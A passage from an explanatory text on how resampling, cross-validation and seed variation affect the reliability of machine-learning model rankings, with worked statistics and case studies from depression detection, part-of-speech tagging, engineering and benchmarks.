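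The average estimates how well an algorithm does with that amount of training data. On the 275 interviews of E-DAIC, an 80/20 split trains on 220, and most algorithms would do somewhat better with all 275. *Hyperparameter Optimization* (Bischl, Binder and colleagues, 2021) describes the trade-off between a smaller training part, which makes the estimate more pessimistic, and a larger one, which leaves fewer test examples and makes each score noisier. Training on less data matters for a ranking if one algorithm needs more data than the other to do well.

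Re-splitting can also unintentionally change what the test measures. The original E-DAIC test set contains only autonomous interviews, so it measures how well the algorithms cope without a human operator. If we pool all 275 interviews and split them at random, the result will instead measure how well they do on a mixture of autonomous and human-operated interviews.

A variant, the *out-of-bootstrap* method, draws the training examples with replacement and tests the model on those never drawn. If we draw 275 times from 275 interviews, about 101 interviews are never drawn. Bouthillier and colleagues prefer this method to cross-validation because they can choose the number of repetitions without changing the size of the training set. Repeated random splitting has the same advantage. In both methods, the repetitions share many examples, so their results are not independent, which complicates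 any error bar computed from them.

### K-fold cross-validation

Random splits may test some examples several times and others never. K-fold cross-validation prevents this:

1. Shuffle the data set and cut it into k parts of equal size, usually five or ten.
2. Set the first part aside, train both algorithms on all the other parts, and test them on the first.
3. Do the same with each of the remaining parts, so that every example serves as a test example exactly once.
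4. Average the k scores of each algorithm and compare the averages.

With k = 5, cross-validation splits E-DAIC into five parts of 55 interviews and trains five models per algorithm. Their average score describes the algorithm, since a clinic would train a sixth model on all the data rather than use one of these five. After one pass, all 275 interviews have contributed to the score, so it no longer depends on which fifth of them was in a single test set. The training examples vary too, though any two training sets share three of the five parts.

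One pass cuts the data in only one way. A new shuffle gives different training sets and different scores, which can change the conclusion. Bouckaert (2004), in *Estimating Replicability of Classifier Learning Experiments*, notes that with some designs for comparing two algorithms on a small data set, repeating the comparison on the same data with a new randomisation gave the same outcome in only two out of three cases. Bischl and colleagues therefore advise repeating the whole procedure with new cuts when the data set is small, and averaging the results.

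The number of parts also determines the size of each test part. Twenty parts give twenty rounds, but each round tests on only 5% of the data. In leave-one-out, the extreme case, each test part is a single example. The training sets are then almost identical and almost as large as the full data set, which nearly removes the pessimism. But according to Bischl and colleagues, many repetitions with fewer parts are often better. Eve and colleagues make a related point in favour of random splits, where the number of rounds doesn't depend on the share of the data used for testing.

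### Retraining with new seeds on one split

Many deep learning researchers keep the official split and repeat only the training:

1. Keep one division into training and test examples throughout.
2. Train both algorithms on the training part with a new seed, which changes such things as the starting weights and the order of the examples.
3. Score the trained models on the test part.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times and compare the average scores.

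Retraining with different random seeds shows whether an algorithm's result depended on a lucky run. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports an experiment with closely related variants of a sparse autoencoder, a tool used to look for interpretable features inside a language model. Training with three seeds produced three different winners on 9 of 34 metrics and two different winners on another 16. The same variant won every time on only the remaining 9.

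A model that wins consistently across runs may still owe its rank to the choice of test examples, because every run uses the same ones. Eve and colleagues separate the error of a test score into two parts. One part changes from run to run, because each trained model gets slightly different examples wrong, and averaging over many seeds reduces it. The other part comes from which examples are in the test set and affects all the runs alike. If the 56 people happen to include several whom every run of B gets wrong, a thousand runs will measure B's low score on these 56 people precisely, but they won't show whether B would also score low on other people. An algorithm without any randomness gives the same result every time, so repeating it on the same data adds no information.

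For language models tested as they are, the equivalent is to ask the same questions again with another seed. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that process images and video, did this three times with one model. The model always output its most probable next word, so little could change between runs, and the standard deviation of the scores was below half a point on all five tasks measured. The paper warns against using this number to judge whether two models differ, because the main source of uncertainty is which items the benchmark contains. It reports bootstrap intervals for that comparison.

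### How much each source contributes

In 2021, Bouthillier and colleagues measured the main sources of variation separately. They used five tasks with neural networks common at the time, including image classification, sentiment analysis of film reviews, and predicting how strongly protein fragments bind to certain immune molecules. For each source, such as the starting weights or the order of the training examples, they trained 200 times with different seeds, holding everything else fixed. To vary the data, they used the out-of-bootstrap method.

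The choice of data caused the most variance. Changing either the starting weights or the order of the examples generally caused less than half as much. Tuning, measured separately with 20 independent searches for good settings by each of three search methods, caused on average about as much variance as the starting weights. These contributions overlap, so they don't add up to the total.

Their procedure changes the training and test examples together, so it doesn't show which of the two matters more. But in the three classification tasks, the variation was close to what the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) predicts from the size of the test set alone. Most of the effect of the data therefore seems to come from the limited number of test examples.

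The same study also measured how much averaging over runs helps. An ideal run repeats every step, including the tuning. When only the starting weights varied, averaging even a large number of runs was about as precise as averaging two ideal ones, and that was on the most favourable task. When everything except the tuning varied, averaging 100 runs was as precise as averaging between 2 and 100 ideal ones, depending on the task. Those 100 runs took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 hours for ideal runs.

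More recent results don't all agree on whether sampling error or the variation between training runs is larger. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a language model that was trained further several times, with only the random seed changed. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points. The size of the test set explains part of the disagreement, because sampling error shrinks as the test set grows, while real differences in quality between runs do not. With 56 questions, the sampling error would have been about ±14 points, or twice the variation between runs.

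*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) comes closer to the older finding. It combined three independent draws of training data with eight seeds per draw, in three settings where agents learned from rewards for success (reinforcement learning). The seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance. In the hardest setting, the choice of training data accounted for 48%, although three draws are too few to measure this share precisely. The rest was variation between runs that neither the data nor the seed explained. Retesting the same trained model always gave the same score.

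The shares that Bouthillier and colleagues found in 2021 depend on the size of the test set, the kind of training and the difficulty of the task, so anyone who wants to know them for a new comparison has to measure them.

### Cases that the data set lacks

All five procedures reuse one sample, so none can add a kind of case that the sample lacks. For example, no resample of E-DAIC's official test set will include an interview in which a human controlled the virtual interviewer. Resampling also can't correct wrong labels or bias in how the data were collected.

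Even a random sample can miss a rare group. If one person in fifty has a speech disorder that causes errors in model A but not model B, there is a 32% chance that none of the 56 people in the test set has it. In that case, none of the bootstrap's 10,000 resamples would include anyone with the disorder, and the spread of the results would not show that the group was missing. Measuring how the models perform for such people requires new data.

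## What happened when rankings were recomputed on resampled data?

Ishikawa and Duke built 96 classifiers for the E-DAIC depression interviews and ranked them twice, once by cross-validation and once on the official test set of 56 people. The classifier that ranked first in cross-validation came 20th on the official test set, and the one that ranked first on the test set had come 41st in cross-validation.

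### 96 classifiers and 56 people

Ishikawa and Duke's 96 classifiers cover every combination of eight sets of inputs, two ways of condensing an interview's many turns into one row of numbers per person, and six learning methods. The inputs ranged from audio, video or transcript alone to all three plus a depression score from a language model that had read the interview. The learning methods included logistic regression, ensembles of decision trees and a small neural network. Each combination went through five-fold cross-validation on the 219 people outside the test set, with the same three seeds. For the official test, the researchers averaged the predictions of the models from all folds and seeds, so a single unlucky training run had little influence on a rank.

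The table sets the agreement between the two rankings beside what two unrelated rankings of 96 models would show on average.

| Measure of agreement | Observed | Unrelated rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.49 | 0 |
| Pairs in opposite order | 25% | 50% |
| Median change of position | 15.5 places | about 28 places |
| Classifiers in both top threes | 0 | 0.09 |
| Classifiers in both top fives | 1 | 0.26 |

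The two rankings agree moderately well over the whole list but hardly better than chance at the top, since even unrelated rankings share at least one of their top five 24% of the time. Presumably some of the 96 classifiers are so weak that any test puts them near the bottom, while the best are too close together for a test on 56 people to separate. The official ranking is therefore less useful for finding the best classifier than a tau of 0.49 suggests.

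Ishikawa and Duke also drew 4,000 bootstrap resamples of the 56 people. The winner of the official test came first in 32.3% of them, and its 95% range ran from 1st to 19th place. Like the 78% for classifier A, the 32.3% comes from resampling data in which the classifier already leads, so it isn't the probability that this classifier is truly the best, although Ishikawa and Duke describe it that way. That probability is likely lower, since the same classifier came only 41st when the test covered four times as many people.

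Chance may not explain all of the disagreement between the two rankings. Ishikawa and Duke caution that the official split also contains a shift between training and test data. The test interviews are all autonomous, unlike the other 219. Some classifiers may really be better at autonomous interviews, and they would rank higher on any test set of that kind, however large. The audit doesn't show how many of the reversed pairs are due to this. One could find out by drawing many random test sets of 56 from the pooled interviews and checking whether the two rankings then agree better.

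The range from 1st to 19th doesn't have this problem, because the bootstrap only redraws people from the official test set. It is also the more useful result for readers of published leaderboards, who usually see only scores on the official test.

### Six taggers and a large test set

An older experiment shows that a large test set does not settle every comparison. Gorman and Bedrick studied part-of-speech taggers, programs that label each word of a text as a noun, a verb and so on. For years, researchers had compared taggers on one standard split of Wall Street Journal articles from the Penn Treebank. The two chose nine taggers published between 2000 and 2018, each reported to have set a record on that split. Three would not compile or run properly, so Gorman and Bedrick retrained the other six and reproduced the published ranking.

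The standard test set has 5,462 sentences with 129,654 tokens (words and punctuation marks). On this set, every pair of taggers differed significantly under McNemar's test. Gorman and Bedrick then drew 20 random splits of the same size, retrained all six taggers on each, and repeated the tests with a Bonferroni correction. They did the same with OntoNotes, in which a single experienced annotator had relabelled most of the same articles. The table shows the results for taggers next to each other in the ranking.

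| Weaker and stronger tagger | Lead on the standard Penn Treebank split | Random Penn Treebank splits with a significant lead | Random OntoNotes splits with a significant lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| TnT, Collins | 0.68 points | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Collins, LAPOS | 0.08 points | 20 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| LAPOS, Stanford | 0.13 points | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Stanford, NLP4J | 0.07 points | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
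| NLP4J, Flair | 0.32 points | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Most of the ranking held on random splits, except for the Stanford tagger's lead over LAPOS. That lead was statistically significant on the standard split, but on only one in twenty random splits.

The drop from significant to "1 of 20" is partly due to the correction, which lowered the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0025. A real but small lead would often pass the first threshold and fail the second. The direction of the difference is more informative. Stanford scored below LAPOS on only 2 of the 20 Penn Treebank splits, so it may well be slightly better on those labels, but on OntoNotes it scored below LAPOS on 14 of 20.

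The lead on the standard split is about 170 tokens. If the two taggers disagree on 2% of tokens, the formula for power shows that detecting a true gap of 0.13 points 80% of the time takes about 93,000 tokens, which the test set has. But if the true gap is only 0.05 points, it takes about 630,000. Both figures are too low in practice, because tokens from the same sentence or article are not independent. Any test set is too small to detect some gaps reliably, and as a field's methods converge, more of its comparisons involve gaps that small.

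Gorman and Bedrick conclude that the Stanford tagger is overfit to the standard split. They suspect that researchers unconsciously adapt their methods to a split that everyone uses, and that journals and conferences mostly publish taggers that beat the record on it. Both tendencies would favour taggers whose lead depends on that test set.

The way they drew the random splits may be another reason. They shuffled individual sentences, so sentences from one article could end up in both the training and test sets, and a word in a test sentence was more likely to have appeared in training. All the taggers scored slightly higher as a result. On the standard split, the Stanford tagger had its largest advantage over LAPOS on words that never occurred in the training data, tagging 90.6% of them correctly while LAPOS tagged 88.7%. A split with fewer such words would shrink its lead even if the lead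 was real.

### Fifteen test points

In engineering, a single measurement can take hours of machine time, and test sets can be even smaller than E-DAIC's. Grewe and Frochte (2026), in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning Under Small-Data Constraints*, predicted how deep a jet of water and abrasive particles cuts into a nickel alloy, given the water pressure, the speed of the jet across the surface and the flow of abrasive. They discarded 25 of their 155 measurements as faulty and set 15 aside as a test set. They later compared the test results with a ten-fold cross-validation that tested on 96 of the other 115.

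They compared models by root mean squared error, in which a few badly predicted deep cuts can outweigh many good predictions. The table shows five of the models. Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, and a Gaussian process fits a smooth surface through the data. The Gaussian processes in the table differ in which extreme measurements their training data excludes and whether they start from a physical formula.

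| Model | Error on 15 points (rank) | Error in cross-validation (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.262 mm (1st) | 0.520 mm (7th) |
| Gaussian process, version 1 | 0.324 mm (3rd) | 0.411 mm (1st) |
| Gaussian process, version 2 | 0.343 mm (4th) | 0.446 mm (4th) |
| Gaussian process, version 3 | 0.374 mm (5th) | 0.437 mm (3rd) |
| Gaussian process with physical formula | 0.467 mm (6th) | 0.432 mm (2nd) |

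Four of the five errors rose in cross-validation, so the 15 test points were probably rather easy. But the winner's error doubled, while no other error rose by more than about 30%, as we would expect if the winner had won partly by luck.

The new ranking is also uncertain. The standard deviation across the ten folds was 0.22 mm for gradient boosting and 0.23 mm for the best Gaussian process, about twice the gap between the two models. Each fold had only nine or ten test points. For two Gaussian processes that were 0.08 mm apart, a paired test over the folds gave a P value of 0.14.

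The order also depends on tuning, and the models in the table mostly used fixed settings. When Grewe and Frochte searched for better settings within each training fold, the error of gradient boosting fell from 0.524 to 0.431 mm, while the best Gaussian process stayed at about 0.41 mm. That would have put gradient boosting roughly level with the second-placed model in the table. The experiment is therefore good evidence that 15 points cannot determine a ranking, but it only weakly supports the conclusion that Gaussian processes are better for this task.

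### How agreement grows with the size of the test set

Most studies compare only two rankings. In *PubTables-v2*, Smock, Sokolov and colleagues (2025) measured how often smaller test sets reproduce the ranking on their full test set of 7,680 pages from scientific articles. The models had to find the tables on each page and convert them into rows and columns of text. The researchers drew 1,000 subsamples without replacement at each of seven sizes, from 63 to 4,000 pages, and ranked the models again on each subsample. They used the models' saved answers, so they didn't need to rerun the models.

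| Pages in the subsample | Neighbouring pairs in the same order | Whole ranking identical |
|---|---|---|
| 63 | 67% | under 1% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 33% |

Two neighbouring models of equal quality would keep their order half the time by chance, so 67% is only a third of the way from chance to certainty. With 500 pages, a respectable size for a benchmark, the figure rose only to about 76%.

Across all pairs of models, however, agreement was already about 90% at 63 pages. Scores on these pages ranged from 0.22 to 0.96 out of 1, so most pairs were easy to order. Average agreement can therefore be high even when the order among close competitors is almost arbitrary. The same is true of Kendall's tau, which expresses the share of pairs in the same order on a different scale, so 90% agreement is a tau of 0.8.

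Reproducing the whole ranking is the strictest criterion, because a single close pair can prevent a match. Smock and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, among other models, and the two scored 0.9102 and 0.9106. A pair that close would swap places in nearly half of the subsamples, at almost any subsample size. This makes an identical ranking unlikely even if the data separate the other models well, so a low rate of identical rankings is less alarming than it looks.

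Rankings from a small sample depend on chance because pages differ and models fail on different ones. If every page were alike, any 63 pages would give the same ranking. Smock and colleagues argue that the instability reflects real diversity among the pages and not merely the noise of a small sample, but that noise comes from the diversity. Their metric adds to the effect by giving more weight to tables with more cells, so a few large tables can dominate a sample of 63 pages.

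The figures for 4,000 pages are somewhat too optimistic as a forecast for new data. Each sample of that size contains more than half of the test set, so scores vary about 30% less than they would on 4,000 new pages. At 63 pages the difference is negligible.

### The best split and the lucky seed

Researchers who try several splits can still get a misleading result if they report the best one. In *Variation in prediction accuracy due to randomness in data division*, Goto (2024) trained 12 learning algorithms to recognise diabetes from the medical records of 768 women, 268 of whom had the disease. Goto used 100 random splits, each with 70% of the records for training and 30% for testing, and 28 combinations of other settings, for a total of 33,600 trained models.

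AdaBoost, which combines many very simple classifiers, had the highest F1 score on any split, 0.764, but its average score of 0.652 ranked sixth. Logistic regression had the highest average, 0.672, and its best score, 0.749, was second only to AdaBoost's. Its worst score was 0.600, higher than any other model's worst score, compared with 0.552 for AdaBoost.

AdaBoost's results varied more from split to split than those of most other algorithms. This variation helps when algorithms are compared by their best split, because an algorithm that is sometimes very good and sometimes poor will have a higher maximum score than a steady one. Among 100 splits, there is nearly always one that makes an algorithm look better than it is, and if a paper reports only one split, readers can't tell whether it was chosen for that reason.

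Otherwise, the rankings by best score and by average mostly agree, putting 57 of the 66 pairs of algorithms in the same order. The average doesn't single out a clear winner either, because logistic regression was only 0.0002 ahead of ridge classification, a closely related method. Goto notes that the experiment covers one small data set and that 100 splits may not be enough.

A lucky seed can also decide a competition. *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff, 2018) describes two contests for systems that choose which of several programs should solve a computational problem. The organisers tested every entry on ten splits of the data in 2015, but used a single split in 2017 to save work. Entries competed on 11 collections of problems, and the lowest average score won. A score of 0 meant always choosing the best program for each problem, and 1 meant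 doing no better than always running the program that was best overall.

ASAP.v2 won the 2017 competition with an average score of 0.38, where lower is better. The next two entries scored 0.40 and 0.43. On one collection of 100 problems, ASAP.v2 scored 0.025, close to perfect, while the median entry scored 1.59. The organisers reran ASAP.v2 on that collection with 1,500 different random seeds, and only about 7 of those runs did as well as its competition run. If ASAP.v2 had got its median score from the reruns on that collection, it would have finished third overall.

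This shows how one good run on 100 problems could decide a contest over 11 collections. It doesn't prove that the third-placed system deserved to win. The organisers picked a collection on which the winner had done particularly well, so some luck was to be expected, and they did not rerun the rival systems, which may have been lucky too. When they tested the differences in average rank across the collections, they found no significant difference among the best six of the eight systems.

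The choice of split also mattered. For another collection, Lindauer and colleagues built a simple system and tested it on 100 random splits. On half of those splits, it closed at most 10% of the gap between a score of 1 and a perfect score of 0. On the competition's official split, it closed 32.5%, compared with 22% for the best entry.

### Unstable scores and unstable ranks

A model's score can change greatly from one split to another while its rank stays the same. If a split puts many hard cases into the test set, all the models score lower, and their order may not change. Goto's data show such shared shifts, since the median score of the 336 models trained on each seed's split differed from seed to seed.

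The effect on ranks depends on how closely the models' scores move together. Suppose that the scores of two models each have a standard deviation of s across splits, and that r is the correlation between them. The difference between the scores then has a standard deviation of

s × √( 2(1 − r) )

When two models' average scores are 3 points apart and each model's score has a standard deviation of 5 points across splits, how often the weaker model leads depends on the correlation between their scores. If the scores are uncorrelated, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 7.1 points, and the weaker model leads on 34% of splits, assuming a normal distribution. With a correlation of 0.5, it leads on 27%. With a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the difference is only 2.2 points, and the weaker model leads on 9%. Each model's own standard deviation is 5 points in all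 three cases, so it isn't enough to work out how often the ranking reverses.

Two often-cited demonstrations of the effect of random splits are therefore limited evidence about rankings, because each follows a single learning algorithm. De Vos and Verberne (2021), in *Small data problems in political research*, re-examined a classifier that Anastasopoulos and Whitford had published in 2019 as part of a guide to machine learning for scholars of public administration. The classifier judged whether a tweet from a US federal agency concerned the agency's moral reputation. The original authors trained it on 140 of their 200 labelled tweets and tested it on the other 60. They reported a precision of 86.7%, the share of flagged tweets that were about moral reputation.

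De Vos and Verberne first reproduced that result exactly, then repeated the procedure with 1,000 other seeds. Precision ranged from 30% to 100%, with an average of 67% and a standard deviation of 14 points. Only 6 of the 1,000 splits matched or exceeded the published figure. The original authors had also used their classifier to label 26,402 further tweets, so the overestimate applies to those labels too.

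Much of the wide range may come from the test, although De Vos and Verberne take it as a sign that the model itself is unstable. About 25 of the 60 test tweets concern moral reputation, and the classifier found 30% of these on average, or between seven and eight. At a precision of 67%, it must have flagged about 11 tweets. The standard error of a proportion of 67% among 11 cases is 14 percentage points, the same as the observed standard deviation, so a classifier that never changed could have produced a spread of roughly this size. The average precision of 67% is still a much better estimate than the published 86.7%.

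In the other demonstration, *Radiomics machine learning study with a small sample size*, An, Park and colleagues (2021) trained a form of regression to tell tumours apart using measurements from MRI brain scans. One task was to separate two kinds of malignant brain tumour in 167 patients. The harder task was to separate low-grade from high-grade meningiomas in 258 patients. For each task, they split the patients at random 1,000 times, with 70% for training, and then did the same with half the patients.

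The performance measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Task | Average test AUC, all patients | Average test AUC, half the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Two malignant tumours | 0.928 ± 0.038 | 0.879 ± 0.072 |
| Low-grade or high-grade meningioma | 0.799 ± 0.045 | 0.697 ± 0.073 |

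The figures after ± are standard deviations across splits. Halving the data raised them by a factor of 1.9 in the first task and 1.6 in the second. A smaller test set alone would raise them by a factor of about 1.4, so the models probably also became more variable with less training data.

On one split of the meningioma data, the model scored 0.882 in cross-validation within the training set and 0.667 on the test set. On another, it scored 0.709 and 0.911. These splits aren't typical, because An and colleagues picked them out of 1,000 as cases of severe mismatch. But they illustrate why high cross-validation results tend to go with low test results. When a fixed group of patients is split, putting more of the easy cases in the training set leaves fewer for the test set.

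The same procedure scored 0.667 or 0.911 depending on the split. If two hospitals had each used one of these splits and published the procedure under different names, readers would have seen a 24-point lead between identical methods. We can't tell from the study how often two methods tested on the same splits would have changed order. Estimating this would require a second method and the correlation between the two methods' scores.

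### Rankings that held

In *Learning Distributed Representations from Reviews for Collaborative Filtering*, Almahairi, Kastner and colleagues (2015) compared four methods for predicting how many stars an Amazon customer would give a product. One ignored the text of reviews, an earlier method sorted the words in reviews into topics, and two new methods used neural networks to learn from the text. They trained and tested each method on the same five folds. Errors varied considerably from fold to fold, but the relative performance of the methods was consistent.

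Five folds can miss an unstable ranking. If two methods swapped places on one fold in five, there would still be a 33% chance of seeing no swap in five folds. Almahairi and colleagues got more convincing evidence by also running the comparison separately in 28 product categories, from art supplies to books. The simpler of the two new methods beat the older topic method in 27 of them. If the two were equally good, each category would be like a coin toss, and a result at least that lopsided would occur about once in five million times. The lead was small in most categories, so the evidence comes from its consistency. In art supplies, the smallest category, the mean squared errors were 1.413 and 1.425, each with a standard error of 0.04, which is too close to show which method was better from that category alone.

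The same data show why models have to be compared on the same split. In its original paper, the topic method had an error of 1.388 for art supplies on a different split. Comparing that figure with the new method's 1.413 would have put the topic method first. The same thing happens with gourmet foods, where the topic method's error was 1.431 in the original paper but 1.486 on the shared split, compared with 1.464 for the new method.

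Comparisons across papers often have this defect. In *Could graph neural networks learn better molecular representation for drug discovery?*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2021) collected published results for models that predict the properties of molecules. For a data set on whether molecules pass from the blood into the brain, the AUCs range from 0.67 to 0.92. The lowest come from a test that separated molecules by their core structure, and most of the others come from random splits, so a ranking based on these results would partly reflect how the data were split.

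The E-DAIC audit evaluated all 96 classifiers on the same official test set of 56 people, yet the top-ranked one kept first place in fewer than a third of the resamples. Using the same test set doesn't remove the part of the error that differs between models, and with only 56 people that part can easily exceed the gap between them. Almahairi and colleagues conclude that a single random split is enough to compare models if all of them use it, which was reasonable for their much larger data set of 35 million reviews.

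The leader was much steadier on Jin and colleagues' 899-question benchmark, keeping first place in 94% of half-size subsamples with the same mix of disciplines as the full set. Jin and colleagues describe their stability figures as preliminary. The questions come from 261 specialised fields, and 42 language models answered each one four times, which reduces the effect of random variation in their answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 53.2%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 49.9% and GPT-5.4 with 48.6%.

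Half-size subsamples vary about as much as bootstrap resamples, so the 94% can be compared with the 32.3% for the winner on E-DAIC. The benchmark has 16 times as many examples as E-DAIC, which alone makes the standard errors about a quarter as large, and far fewer models scored close to its leader. Still, keeping first place in 94% of such subsamples means the leader is only about 1.6 standard errors ahead of the second model. That corresponds to a P value of about 0.1, which narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05.

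Lower down, the order is less certain. For the top ten models, the average tau of 0.89 in half-size subsamples means that two or three of the 45 pairs changed places on average. The ninth and tenth models were only 0.17 points apart, so they must often have been one of those pairs, while the third model was 3.6 points ahead of the fourth. Jin and colleagues recommend reading the list as a few tiers rather than as an exact order.

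## Can the spread over repeated splits serve as an error bar?

Goto tested every algorithm on 100 random splits of the medical records of the same 768 women. Because the splits reuse the same records, the 100 scores are not independent, and dividing their standard deviation by √100 does not give a valid standard error for the average. With 10,000 splits, this calculation would make the error bar ten times smaller, although the extra splits would add no information about how an algorithm would do on other women.

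### Splits that share examples

Suppose we pool the 275 interviews of E-DAIC and repeatedly set 55 of them aside for testing. On average, two of these test sets share 11 people, and their training sets share 176. If the 275 people happen to be easy to classify, the scores on all the splits will tend to be too high.

Let σ² be the variance of the score from one split, counting both the luck of the split and the luck of which 275 people are in the data set. Let τ be the covariance between the scores from two splits of the same data set, a measure of how much they rise and fall together. The variance of an average of K scores is the sum of K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, divided by K²:

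σ²/K + τ(K − 1)/K

As K grows, σ²/K goes to zero and the rest of the variance approaches τ. Extra splits average out the random variation from how the data are split, but the variance never falls below τ because no split adds a new person. The same formula holds for the difference between two algorithms' scores.

An error that all the scores share shifts them equally, so it doesn't add to their spread. The sample variance of the K scores therefore estimates σ² − τ, and the naive calculation divides this by K. The true variance of the mean is larger than (σ² − τ)/K by exactly τ, so the naive error bar omits the part of the variance that more splits cannot reduce.

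To get a rough value for τ, assume that a score depends only on the test examples. The scores from two splits are then correlated only because their test sets overlap. If t is the share of the data used for testing, two random test sets have on average a share t of their examples in common, so τ = tσ². With t = 0.2, the variance of the average is 0.36σ² after five splits, 0.28σ² after ten and 0.208σ² after a hundred. More splits cannot bring it below 0.2σ², which is the variance of a single test on all 275 people, five times as many as one test set contains.

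Real scores also depend on the training examples, and this dependence can make τ larger. If the 275 interviews happen to be good training material, every model trained on 220 of them benefits.

### Tests with too many false positives

Researchers long used the naive standard error in a *paired t-test*, which divides the average difference between two algorithms by its standard error. In 1998 Dietterich measured the false-positive rates of five tests, meaning how often each test indicates a difference between equally good algorithms. The t-test on several random splits had such a high rate in some situations that Dietterich advised never using it. Dietterich also advised never using a test that compares two accuracies without pairing the examples. A t-test on the folds of one cross-validation had a slightly elevated rate, as Bouckaert recounts.

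Repeating the cross-validation makes the problem worse. Bouckaert measured false-positive rates for the rank sum test, which ranks the differences by size instead of using the sizes themselves. A correct test at the usual threshold would have a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Values that enter the test | False positives |
|---|---|
| The differences from one cross-validation | 11% |
| All differences from repeated cross-validation | 55% |
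| One average difference per repetition | 60% |
| Averages of sorted differences | 4% |

Averaging within each repetition gave the worst result. Each average uses the whole data set, so the averages are close to one another, while the error they share is as large as before. The last row shows Bouckaert's remedy, which sorts the differences within each repetition, then averages the largest ones across repetitions, then the second largest, and so on. This gives one value per fold, with about as much spread as in a single cross-validation. These values aren't independent either, so the 4% was found by experiment and isn't guaranteed.

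### The 5×2 test

Dietterich's own proposal was the *5×2 test*. It cuts the data into random halves, trains on each half and tests on the other, and does this five times. If d₁₁ is the difference between the algorithms in the first of the ten tests, and s₁² to s₅² are the variances of the two differences within each round, the test statistic is

t = d₁₁ / √( (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄² + s₅²) / 5 )

A value beyond ±2.57 on the 5×2 test is significant. The two halves in a round share no examples, so neither the two training sets nor the two test sets overlap. Dietterich recommended this test for algorithms that are practical to run ten times, and McNemar's test for those that can be run only once. The 5×2 test was slightly more powerful and also captured variation from the choice of training data.

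The weakness of the 5x2cv t-test is that its numerator uses only one of the ten differences. Suppose the five rounds give differences of (5, 1), (2, 0), (3, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 1) points. The five variances add up to 14, so t = 5/√(14/5) = 2.99, which is significant. If the two halves of the first round had come in the opposite order, t would be 1/√(14/5) = 0.60. *Combined 5x2cv F-Test for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Alpaydin, 1998) points out that the result can depend on factors that should not affect it. It proposes a version that combines several such statistics by dividing the sum of all ten squared differences by twice the sum of the variances. In this example, that gives 46/28 = 1.64, far below the threshold of 4.74. In Alpaydin's simulations, the new version had fewer false positives and more power.

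Another source of variation is how much the random halves of different rounds overlap. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Block-regularized 5 × 2 Cross-validated McNemar's Test for Comparing Two Classification Algorithms*, cut the data into eight blocks and combine them so that any two training sets from different rounds share about a quarter of the data set. They also give the variance of the disagreement rate d when it is averaged over the ten tests:

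(1 + ρ₁ + 8ρ₂) × d(1 − d) / (5n)

Here ρ₁ is the correlation between two tests in the same round, and ρ₂ is the correlation between tests in different rounds. If the results depend only on the test examples, ρ₁ is 0, ρ₂ is ½, and the variance is d(1 − d)/n, the same as from testing each of the n examples once. Ten independent tests would have a fifth of that variance.

Every version of the 5×2 test trains the models on only half of the data, about 137 interviews on E-DAIC, so its result may not hold for models trained on all 275.

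### The corrected t-test

Nadeau and Bengio found a way to keep larger training sets. In *Inference for the Generalization Error*, first published in 1999, they proposed new variance estimates that take both the training and the test examples into account. One of them became known as the *corrected resampled t-test*. It assumes that τ = tσ². The sample variance s² of the differences then estimates (1 − t)σ², so we can replace σ² by s²/(1 − t) in the formula for the variance of an average. The result is

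s² × ( 1/K + n_test/n_train )

The naive version is s²/K. The added ratio of test to training examples doesn't shrink as the number of splits grows.

With 100 splits into 90% training and 10% test data, the factor in brackets rises from 0.01 to 0.01 + 1/9 = 0.121. The corrected standard error is therefore √12.1, or about 3.5, times the naive one. Suppose one algorithm leads by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points across the splits. The naive standard error is 0.4 points, which gives t = 2.5 and a P value of 0.01. The corrected standard error is 1.4 points, which gives t = 0.72 and a P value of 0.47. With 1,000 splits and the same average and spread, the naive t would rise to 7.9, but the corrected t only to 0.75.

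Nadeau and Bengio report that in simulations their tests had good power and, unlike other available tests, didn't produce too many false positives. However, the correction relies on the assumption about τ. When the quality of the trained models depends strongly on the examples that all the training sets share, τ is larger than tσ² and the corrected error bar is still too short.

### Why the scores can't supply the missing term

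A better method would estimate τ from the data instead of assuming a value. But according to Eve and colleagues, Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no formula based on the errors from a single run of k-fold cross-validation gives an unbiased estimate of the variance for every population.

A small calculation shows where the difficulty lies. Let μ be the expected value of each of the K scores. The average of the squared scores then has the expected value σ² + μ², and the average product of two different scores has the expected value τ + μ². Subtracting one from the other removes the unknown μ² but gives σ² − τ, which is the spread we already had. To get the variance of the average, we need σ² with weight 1/K and τ with weight (K − 1)/K. These weights add up to 1, so the same combination of squares and products always contains an extra μ². In a comparison of two algorithms, μ is the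 true lead, which is what we wanted to find out in the first place. (This argument covers only formulas made of squares and products. Bengio and Grandvalet's proof covers all formulas.)

A second, independent data set would solve the problem, because the product of two independent scores has the expected value μ². *A U-Statistic Estimator for the Variance of Resampling-Based Error Estimators* (Fuchs, Hornung and colleagues, 2013) shows that a single data set can provide such a pair if the training sets are small enough. The data must have room for two training sets and two test examples that don't overlap, so a training set can contain at most one fewer than half of the examples. For the 275 interviews, the limit is 136. Within this limit, the variance has an unbiased estimate, which leads to a test whose false-positive rate approaches the chosen threshold as the data set grows. The theory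 covers algorithms without random steps. As with the 5×2 test, the result applies to algorithms trained on less than half of the data.

### Intervals that assume a stable algorithm

Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, avoid the small training sets by assuming more about the algorithm. Their interval is easy to compute. Run k-fold cross-validation once and let R be the share of errors among all n examples. The 95% interval is

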